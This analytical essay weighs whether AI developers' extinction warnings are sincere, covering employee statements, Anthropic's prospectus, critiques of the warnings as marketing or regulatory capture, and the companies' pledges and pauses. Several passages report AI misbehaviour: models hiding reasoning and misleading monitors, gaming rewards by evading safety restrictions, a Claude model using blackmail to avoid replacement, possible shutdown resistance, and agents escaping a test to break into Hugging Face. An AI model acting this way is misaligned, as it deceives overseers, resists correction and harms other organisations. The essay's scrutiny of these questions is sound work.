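Most of the employees who spoke under their own names asked for something short of a halt. On 12 September Hubinger backed Amodei's call for pacing in a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026). He wrote, "If we are to survive, we must pace the frontier," and added that the speed of development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Taken literally, this means Anthropic could still keep its systems safe at a lower speed, which is a reason for a slowdown.

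Coxon went further, saying that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He did not think the world was on track to prevent one, though he was optimistic about agreements between American developers, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more likely. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI, wrote in his comment on the July letter that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". He wanted governments to have the option ready but did not ask them to use it yet.

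The employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill asked for much more, because the bill combines a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times names two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should be taking that gamble. The other, Swante Scholz, writes software for Google DeepMind but was speaking only for himself. He called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path.

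Scholz had also signed the July letter, with a comment that his company was contributing to a dangerous race. Supporting the bill was riskier for him than signing the letter, and so is stronger evidence of his sincerity, because he was publicly asking Congress to outlaw something his employer may be trying to build. His estimate is far higher than Hubinger's, and the newspaper gives no reasons for it. He said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is not a full endorsement of a permanent ban and sounds more like one that lasts until someone shows superintelligence to be safe.

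### Fears about unreleased models

The most direct demands for a halt come from anonymous sources. On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones and were struggling to control them in tests. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources said that some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or written misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They also described models that got better at gaming their training rewards as they became more capable, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions.

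Business Today's *Stop training new models* says that some of the employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also a debate about whether to keep the most capable models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would do little about a model that its developers cannot contain, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Someone who accepts this, and also believes that the models are out of control, could fairly easily conclude that nobody should train them.

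Anonymity lets people speak who would otherwise stay silent, but it makes their statements hard to weigh. Readers cannot tell how many of the two dozen wanted training to stop, or whether those people had tested the models themselves. The anonymous sources also risked less than Coxon did. However, part of what they said fits OpenAI's monitorability study from the same month, although the sources claimed to have seen models disguise their reasoning and the researchers did not. If the sources are right, developers have now seen a problem they had previously only expected.

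One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety schemes would then stop working. OpenAI had made much the same forecast in 2023.

Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that several employees thought their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were and feared they would choose profit over safety. This is hard to reconcile with Coxon's account of leaders who are privately more afraid than they admit, though the two accounts may be about different leaders. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Casar answered that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. A congressional hearing would help because witnesses could explain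 what they saw and would face penalties for lying under oath.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its Form S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Press accounts also quote an earlier draft, which Wang and Soni described for Reuters in September, and the two are easy to confuse. The table also includes SpaceX, which is a competitor because it owns xAI.

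| Document | Pages on risk factors | Pages counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September draft | About 80 | 261 (main body) | About 31% |
| Anthropic, public S-1 of 26 October | 93 | 335 | About 28% |
| SpaceX prospectus | About 38 | 277 (main body) | About 14% |

The slightly lower share in October does not show that Anthropic had become less worried, because the journalists counted the pages differently.

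In the October filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the Associated Press's summary, the danger arises if developers build and operate advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponise the systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. CBS News reports that Anthropic also warns that models could "resist shutdown" and could use blackmail to "preserve the model's continued operation or access". Anthropic adds that a model that helps to build its successors might pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

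In the draft, Anthropic wrote that models' possible awareness of its evaluations creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. This statement supports the claim that alignment is unsolved more directly than the phrase about existential risk does, because it concerns Anthropic's own methods. But neither the Associated Press nor CBS News mentions it when describing the October filing, so campaigners should cite it as a statement from the draft.

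### Why a long list of risks is weak evidence

Before the filing appeared, the news site The State of AI argued that Anthropic had for years been able to talk about existential risk with little consequence, and would now have to do so in a document that its officers and directors signed. But the law mostly punishes companies for leaving risks out, so a signed warning is weaker evidence of what the company believes than it may seem.

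Under US securities law, investors can sue if a registration statement (of which the prospectus is the main part) contains a false statement about something important or omits something they needed to know. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. If a danger materialises, a company is much easier to defend if it described that danger in the filing. Specific warnings can also protect its optimistic forecasts in court. Adding another risk is a small burden by comparison, even if the risk section then runs to more than 15 pages and the SEC requires a summary of up to two pages.

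A company would therefore include extinction in its filing if its directors thought the chance was 20%, and quite possibly if they thought it was one in a million and worried about a lawsuit. Since the warning is likely in both cases, it should not change anyone's estimate of the risk by much. The number of pages a filing devotes to risk is clearly not a measure of what the chief executive believes either. Musk has put the chance of annihilation at 10–20%, but his company SpaceX devoted less than half as many pages to risk as Anthropic did, though the comparison is rough because SpaceX also builds rockets.

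The warning also does little to deter investors. Mowshowitz remarks, while comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, that the two will perform identically if the company kills everyone. Investors can reduce their exposure to lawsuits or a chip shortage by buying something else, but not their exposure to human extinction. The warning is therefore unlikely to lower the share price much, and because it does the company so little financial harm, it is not really a statement against interest.

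Anthropic's warning to investors about human extinction may show mainly that its lawyers had read the company's earlier statements, in which case it should not count as a separate piece of evidence. Amodei had by then warned about catastrophe for years, and Hubinger's post had been on front pages. If Anthropic had said nothing, anyone who later sued it could have asked why it had not told investors about a danger that its head of alignment science knew about. The warning is arguably not ordinary boilerplate, since Wang and Soni note that few companies, if any, have ever warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction, so the lawyers could not simply have copied it from another prospectus. But the earlier statements gave them a reason to include it.

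Risk factors are more useful when they concern things that have already happened. In 2025 Anthropic had published tests in which a Claude model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, so the line about blackmail rests on an experiment that others can examine. CBS News also lists gaining access to other organisations' systems among the things Anthropic's models could do, and Anthropic had announced that summer that its models had done this. US courts have sometimes allowed investors to sue companies that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had come true. This gives companies some reason to describe past events accurately, but there is no similar check on what they say about the end of humanity.

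### A filing that may say too little

Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He writes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", treats alignment problems mostly as prosaic ones, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

The filing's wording supports him, at least compared with what the company's leaders write elsewhere. In 2023 Anthropic said that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to behave reliably well. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Both are plain statements about the present, whereas in the filing AI progress "could" outpace Anthropic's ability to evaluate and safeguard its models, and this "could adversely affect our business".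 The founders' letter to investors says that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good", which is also true of ordinary tools and omits the possibility that the system acts on its own.

Genre explains some of this. In a risk factor, a company has to explain how investors might lose money, so it describes even a catastrophe in terms of damage to its reputation or new regulation. An essayist can discuss what would happen to everyone else. But nothing prevents a company from telling investors that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence, if its head of alignment science believes that. Investors in a drug company would expect to be told if it had no way of testing whether its main product was safe.

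A securities filing can both exaggerate danger and understate it. Lawyers benefit from a long list of risks, and people selling shares benefit from calm language, so a filing is likely to list many risks and describe them mildly. Hubinger's unreviewed post on X is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's researchers think than 93 pages that lawyers and bankers had strong reasons to edit.

The filing is more informative about Anthropic's plans. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which its models build their successors, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. It also says that it will not pace development alone. A company has little to gain from inventing a dependence on recursive self-improvement, and could face lawsuits for misdescribing its strategy. Anthropic also warns in the filing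 that models built this way could carry flaws it might not detect.

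## Whether the warnings serve the companies' interests

Critics have said since at least March 2023 that AI companies benefit from frightening people, though they disagree about how. Some think fear helps sell the companies' products. Others think it wins the companies favourable laws, draws attention away from harm they are already doing, or brings them staff and prestige. Each explanation fits some warnings much better than others.

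### Fear as advertising

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that such warnings serve as marketing. Altman had recently said he was "a little bit scared" of OpenAI's technology. In Merchant's view, OpenAI was selling that technology's power, so frightening descriptions of it would not put customers off. Curious people would try the service, and companies would buy it for fear that their competitors would adopt it first. Merchant cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers' fear of missing out drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

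This explains claims that AI will transform work, or that it could do great harm in the wrong hands, better than it explains an admission that developers cannot control what they are building. A bank wants powerful software, but it also wants software that follows instructions. In 2023 a company could avoid alarming such customers by attributing the danger to a distant superintelligence. Pachocki's 2026 essays are partly about current models, and reading that a developer is losing the ability to monitor its models seems unlikely to make customers keener to buy them.

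Amodei has answered the accusation several times. In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* challenged him over the claim that he was exaggerating the risks to help Anthropic's business. He replied that his concerns were genuine and that people could already verify some of his claims, though others would depend on the future. CBS News also reported that about 300,000 businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. The warnings had evidently not scared these customers away, but this does not show that the warnings attracted them.

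By August 2026 some critics were blaming Amodei for the public's gloomy view of AI. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes at length, he replied that the cause was decades of distrust of companies and governments. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and Fortune (2026) quotes him telling critics to say so "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing". The complaint that his warnings turned the public against AI is hard to reconcile with the complaint that they are advertising. Both could be true if businesses buy what voters dislike, but a critic who makes both complaints should make that argument.

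The marketing charge returned in September 2026 over Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet. Axios reports the accusation that his post was deliberate fear marketing before the company's share sale, but names nobody who made it. The timing looks convenient, since Anthropic sold its shares in November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale in history according to The Week's *Anthropic*. But an advertisement would more naturally have said that the danger was great and that Anthropic's researchers knew what to do about it, whereas Hubinger said that his own field had not found the answer. The size of the sale does not show that his post helped, since investors might have paid as much without it.

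Coxon, whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, said his fears were not a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune (2026). Wilcox (2026) says in a hostile opinion column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, that a communications firm named DEY was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day and had also worked with people associated with MIRI. If that is right, somebody organised publicity for the warning. But MIRI wants the work of companies like Anthropic shut down, so the connection suggests a campaign against the company more than one on its behalf.

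### Rules that incumbents can afford

The regulatory capture argument is that companies spread fear to obtain laws that hurt their smaller competitors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, made this argument in 2023. He said some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". (Anyone can download and run an open-source model, which threatens companies that charge for access.) According to Business Insider, he expected the fear to produce licensing rules that could crush innovation. In a post quoted by Futurism, LeCun, who then worked for Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

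The investor Marc Andreessen gave the fullest version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his firm, a16z, published in 2023. He borrowed an economists' story about the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining society, while bootleggers supported it because they made fortunes selling illegal alcohol. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists truly believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want a government-approved cartel. His modern example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to restrain the largest banks. He says those banks helped shape the law and then grew much larger. He made the same argument on a podcast, and when Fortune (2023) asked his firm which "big companies" he meant, it gave no examples.

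Andreessen's story could be true even if the warnings are sincere and correct. He says that Baptists can be genuine, and even right, and still provide cover for bootleggers. He also concedes that questioning people's motives is not enough, and goes on to argue that a computer program is not alive and so has no goals of its own. Anyone who wants to dismiss the warnings needs an argument like this one, about the danger itself.

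The companies have something to gain. In the summer of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a proposal for regulating frontier models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. Axios points out that their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers. But all three proposals would apply only to the small class of frontier models, so most start-ups would be exempt unless they tried to compete at the frontier.

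A company trying to capture regulation also needs voters and legislators to be worried enough to require licences but not so worried that they ban the product. "We have no method for controlling this" is dangerous for such a company to say because it is a better argument for a ban than for a licence, and Sanders and Casar used it to argue for a ban. The companies may have misjudged the reaction, but their plainest admissions go further than a capture strategy needs.

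In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's White House adviser on AI, also accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that the attack led Amodei to publish a statement about the company's work with the government. LeCun repeated his accusation after Anthropic reported an AI-driven cyberattack and a senator called for tougher rules. The Decoder reports that he thought companies were using questionable studies to shut out open-source competitors. In an archived 2026 post, Amodei answers that people in Silicon Valley treat regulation and regulatory capture as the same thing, while many people elsewhere think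 of regulation as a limit on corporate power.

Anthropic has designed at least one experiment with policymakers in mind. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team, who said the point of the test in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to affect people who had never thought about misalignment. That purpose is a fair reason to doubt that the scenario was typical, but it does not make the result false. A researcher who believed in the danger would have the same reason to look for a vivid demonstration.

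The accusers have interests too, so ignoring everyone with money at stake would mean ignoring most of the people in this argument. Andreessen invests in start-ups that new rules might burden, and LeCun's employer was giving away open models when he first made the charge. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, complained to Fortune (2025) of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". On the other side, Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and told readers that his firm owned part of it.

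### Distraction from present harm

The main statement of the distraction argument came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a 2021 paper about the dangers of language models. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published it in March 2023 (DAIR 2023). They wrote that talk of imaginary "powerful digital minds" hid what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They also objected that describing AI as an agent shifts responsibility from its builders to the AI itself.

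Their target was the open letter asking for a six-month pause, which campaigners had organised and the heads of the leading developers had not signed. A year later, a commentary in Fortune (2024) made a similar argument against the companies, saying that Big Tech talks about keeping future AI safe so that the public will overlook its failure to deal with misinformation and cybercrime now.

The claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms has not held up well. People were angry about data centres before the extinction warnings of September 2026 went viral, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks the anger gave those warnings an audience. He cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Concern about the present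 seems to have made people more receptive to warnings about the future. The two kinds of harm also overlap more than they did in 2023. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a failure of alignment harmed another company.

The point about responsibility is still a good one. "AI may escape human control" makes it sound as if no one is causing the risk, while "we are building something we may not be able to control" makes clear who is. Campaigners who want to hold a company to its admission should look for the second kind of sentence.

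### Recruitment and prestige

An essay in Undark suggests that researchers benefit from talk of extinction because it makes their work look important. Andreessen makes the same point with a remark he attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." This motive, unlike the wish to sell a product, fits admissions of ignorance quite well, because an unsolved problem on which humanity's survival depends is about the most important thing a researcher could work on.

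The warnings also help companies hire, as OpenAI's 2023 announcement and Coxon's move to Anthropic suggest. But people who join because they believe the warnings will notice if their managers don't believe them, so a company that was only pretending to worry would take a considerable risk by hiring many people like Coxon.

### Warnings from before the products

Some of the same people gave the same warnings before they had an AI product to sell. In February 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT's release, Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator when he published the essay with his line about the greatest threat to humanity. In a second part, he asked governments to regulate the technology. Shane Legg wrote in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that careful preparation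 might avert disaster. In 2011, when DeepMind had investors but no product, he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century.

Legg's thesis is better evidence than Altman's essay, because Altman helped found OpenAI within ten months of publishing the essay, and writing about a grave danger can help a new laboratory attract donors and staff. Still, neither man could have been promoting a chatbot when he wrote. The early statements cannot show why the companies repeat the warnings now, since a person can start saying something because he believes it and continue because it has become useful.

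Academics with nothing to sell agree that the danger is serious. Hinton signed the 2023 extinction statement (Goudarzi, 2023), and Bengio gives similar warnings from a university. DAIR's statement objects that many academics depend on Silicon Valley's money, but that hardly explains why they would endorse a warning that might lead governments to restrict Silicon Valley. A better objection is that not every signatory believes AI could cause human extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but he writes in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he does not believe this. He took the statement to mean that AI deserves serious attention without panic.

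Proving that the companies issued the warnings out of self-interest would not settle whether the warnings are true. The New Republic compares AI companies with the oil producers, including Shell and Saudi Aramco, that in 2015 announced their support for an effective climate agreement. Many of them backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. The comparison is unflattering to the AI companies, but the climate was warming regardless of Shell's motives for saying so.

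### Why people trust statements against interest

American courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so contrary to their financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it to be true. The reasoning is that people do not usually say things that harm their own interests unless they have good reason to believe them.

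In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that hurt the speaker. A suspect who says "I carried the drugs, but they belonged to my boss" hurts himself with the first half and helps himself with the second, and the court observed that mixing the two is an effective way to lie. Developers' warnings often mix them too. A company that says "We don't know how to align superintelligence" may hurt itself, but it helps itself by adding "so careful people like us should build it first." Its candour in the first statement is no reason to believe the second.

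Listeners tend to find a speaker more persuasive when he argues against his own interest. *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, 1966) describes experiments in which students read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, arguing for either stronger or weaker courts. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. The experiments measured only whether the students were persuaded, and the students could not check whether the criminal meant what he said. Someone who understands the effect can exploit it by appearing to argue against his own interest.

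### Whether these warnings are against interest

Some of these statements serve a developer's interests better than others. A developer plainly benefits from saying that AI will be enormously powerful. Asking for regulation could help or hurt it, depending on the rules. Saying that nobody can align a superintelligence mostly works against a company that plans to build one, though it hurts less when the company says that no laboratory has a solution, since competitors then look no better. A company hurts itself most by reporting that its own safety methods are getting worse.

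The warnings have hurt frontier developers politically by annoying the US government. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, Trump called the fears "a hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that if the laboratories could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

Anthropic seems unsure whether safety work is profitable. In its draft prospectus, it told investors that building trustworthy AI is a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that, in the same document, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. Both remarks are about making AI safe, which costs far more than issuing a warning.

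Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange in which Amodei listed decisions that had lost the company money or favour, and pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Amodei is right, and this is a problem for the critics, because if warnings, silence and sacrifices are all equally good evidence of a scheme, none of them helps show whether there is one. Critics have to say how much more often a scheming company would do these things than an honest one would.

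### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a sincere company, meaning one whose leaders believe what they say, would issue a certain warning with probability 0.6, and an insincere one with probability 0.2. Someone who begins with no idea which kind of company they are dealing with, and so gives each a probability of 0.5, should then conclude:

P(sincere | warning) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

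Now suppose that the warning is also good marketing, so that an insincere company would issue it with probability 0.5. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%, that the company is sincere. The warning is now very weak evidence of sincerity, even though a sincere company is as likely to issue it as before.

| Chance that an insincere company would warn | Result starting from 50% | Result starting from 20% |
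|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 16% |

A warning is evidence against a company's sincerity only in the last row, where an insincere company would be more likely to give it than a sincere one. Few critics make a claim that strong. Most of their arguments, if correct, show only that the warning is uninformative and should leave people's opinions unchanged.

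The real probabilities are unknown, but other companies' behaviour is a clue. If frightening people reliably sold AI, other companies that profit from AI's reputation for power should be doing it too. Huang's company earns more from enthusiasm about AI than almost any other, and he calls the fears a distraction. This suggests that the chance of an insincere warning is well below 0.8, though the strategy might suit Anthropic but not a chip maker. The chance must also vary with the content, and is probably high for "our technology will change everything" and low for "our monitoring is getting worse".

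### Repetition and error

If a warning of the first kind is three times as likely to come from a sincere company as from an insincere one, two independent warnings would raise the probability that the company is sincere from 50% to 90%, and five would raise it above 99%. But if one press office approves all five, the last four add almost nothing, and the probability stays near 75%. The same caution applies to colleagues. Lichtenberg reports that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Each took his own risk by speaking, so their statements together are good evidence that people at Anthropic mean what they say. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real, because the researchers work at the same company and have probably heard many of the same arguments.

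The size of a warning's audience is also not evidence that the warning is true. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days. Leike's similar post in 2024 got 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about a million in two days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible as people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience does not make him more credible than Sharma.

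A warning can be true or false whether or not the speaker is sincere. Suppose that sincere warnings are true 80% of the time and insincere ones 50% of the time. If the chance that a company is sincere is 75%, its warning is true with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 73%. If the chance of sincerity is only 55%, the probability falls to about 67%. In this example, the dispute over whether the warnings are marketing changes the result by six percentage points. How often sincere experts are right can matter more. If their warnings were true only 55% of the time, the 73% figure would fall to about 54%. A sincere researcher is likely to be much more accurate when describing his own work than when forecasting extinction.

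## What the companies did after warning

A company gives up little by publishing a warning. The sacrifices it makes afterwards are usually a better guide to whether its leaders believe the warning, though some turn out to help the business.

### When an act is a costly signal

Suppose that a precaution costs a company C, in lost revenue or lost time. It also brings benefits worth B to any company that takes it, such as goodwill, recruits or fewer lawsuits. A company whose leaders believe their own warnings values the reduction in danger as well, and V stands for that extra value. An indifferent company will take the precaution only if B is greater than C, while a worried one will take it if B + V is greater than C. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart only when

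B < C < B + V

If the precaution pays for itself, both kinds of company take it. If it is too expensive, neither does.

Competition makes V smaller. When a rival will build the same model a month later, one company's pause hardly reduces the danger, so its leaders can believe their warnings and still keep building. Continuing to build AI is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. But an indifferent company could give the same excuse, so the most informative acts are unprofitable ones that a company could take without falling far behind.

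### The fate of the 20% pledge

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to superintelligence alignment. Keeping the pledge, unlike making it, would have shown commitment, because a chip that the alignment team used could not also train or run a product. But half a dozen people familiar with the team said that it never received anything close to 20%, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said that OpenAI gave the team far less than promised in its quarterly computing budget reviews, and that executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

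It is unclear exactly what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The newsletter Tech Brew summarises a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI could have claimed that this was on schedule under the third interpretation, but a pledge that a company can keep for three years by doing very little is weak evidence of commitment when it is made.

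The promised amount was 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would also have become a smaller share of the total as the company added more. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, for example, the full amount would have been 2.5% of the total by July 2026.

In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI dissolved the team, which had about 25 members left, and folded its work into wider research, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites. Altman and Brockman wrote that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing much more than theoretical methods for future ones. This may have been an honest change of mind about which research was useful, but it does not explain why OpenAI had earlier refused the team chips.

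Office politics might explain the shortage. Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that. Without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to win an argument over chips. One source disagreed and said the problem had existed from the start, in which case the quarrel with Altman cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI got the publicity and the recruits in 2023 and seems to have delivered only a small part of what it had announced.

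### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called both figures conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

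The OpenAI and Anthropic percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that OpenAI promised more than three times what Anthropic delivers. OpenAI promised a share of all the computing power it had secured by a certain date, including what it needed for customers, and meant to spend it on one problem over four years. Anthropic reported a share of the computing power it used for research in one week, and counted every kind of safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes Anthropic's figures as 6 to 12% of its "computing resources", which a reader could easily take to mean the company's whole supply.

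Converting Anthropic's figure into a share of its total computing power would require knowing how much of that power serves customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log and disclose this, and gives a hypothetical example of a company that spends 66% of its computing power on capability research. If safety took 6% of that company's research computing, it would take about 4% of the total.

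Even a company indifferent to the risk would do some safety research, because customers want models that follow instructions. Only spending beyond that level is evidence of concern about the risk, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the 6% is beyond it. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much money it spends on safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. This suggests that both competition and the needs of the research help determine the 6%.

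The share of computing power that goes to safety research could matter a great deal. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If development at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety early on reduces the chance to 14% in his baseline case. That result depends heavily on his assumptions, but a chief executive who believed numbers close to his would have trouble defending a 6% share unless the company's safety researchers could not make use of more chips.

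### The pledge to pause

In September 2026, Sanders's office cited Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company had dropped that pledge in February, when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets safety conditions for its models. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

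Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, later listed this change among the actions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic really was. He also criticised a second, weaker set of rules that Anthropic had written alongside the policy, which contained nothing binding about models used inside the company. According to Zvi, Amodei replied at length and defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

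The argument for flexibility is reasonable. A company that has to stop while a less careful rival overtakes it may leave the world in more danger, and nobody in 2023 could foresee how close the race would be. Critics argue that Anthropic took credit for the promise while its models were too weak to trigger it, then withdrew it as they neared that point. The timing partly supports them. By November 2026, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Under the old pledge, it might then have had to show that its safeguards were adequate or stop.

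Withdrawing a promise openly is at least more honest than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. Campaigners cannot accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment it has withdrawn, but they can fairly ask why anyone should rely on its next one.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its work at least twice in 2026. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days after that run resumed, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

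In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and later said this had hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. It then halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates this decision to 28 September.

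These pauses slowed OpenAI in a close race, but an indifferent company would also have had good reasons to pause. OpenAI's agents had attacked another business, and carrying on as before could have led to lawsuits, investigations and harsher laws. The benefit B was therefore large, so the pauses are weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because the company gave up a planned release. But OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, and few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. A company that cared only about revenue might also have delayed the model as a faulty product.

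The Italian news site Punto Informatico is sceptical for another reason. *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* points out that OpenAI announced even more powerful models in the months after it suspended training, and questions whether the company's latest proposals will also go unimplemented. OpenAI paused to add safeguards and then continue, so resuming work does not prove that the pause was for show. But without an outside check on those safeguards, the public has only OpenAI's word that they were good enough.

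### Anthropic's delay

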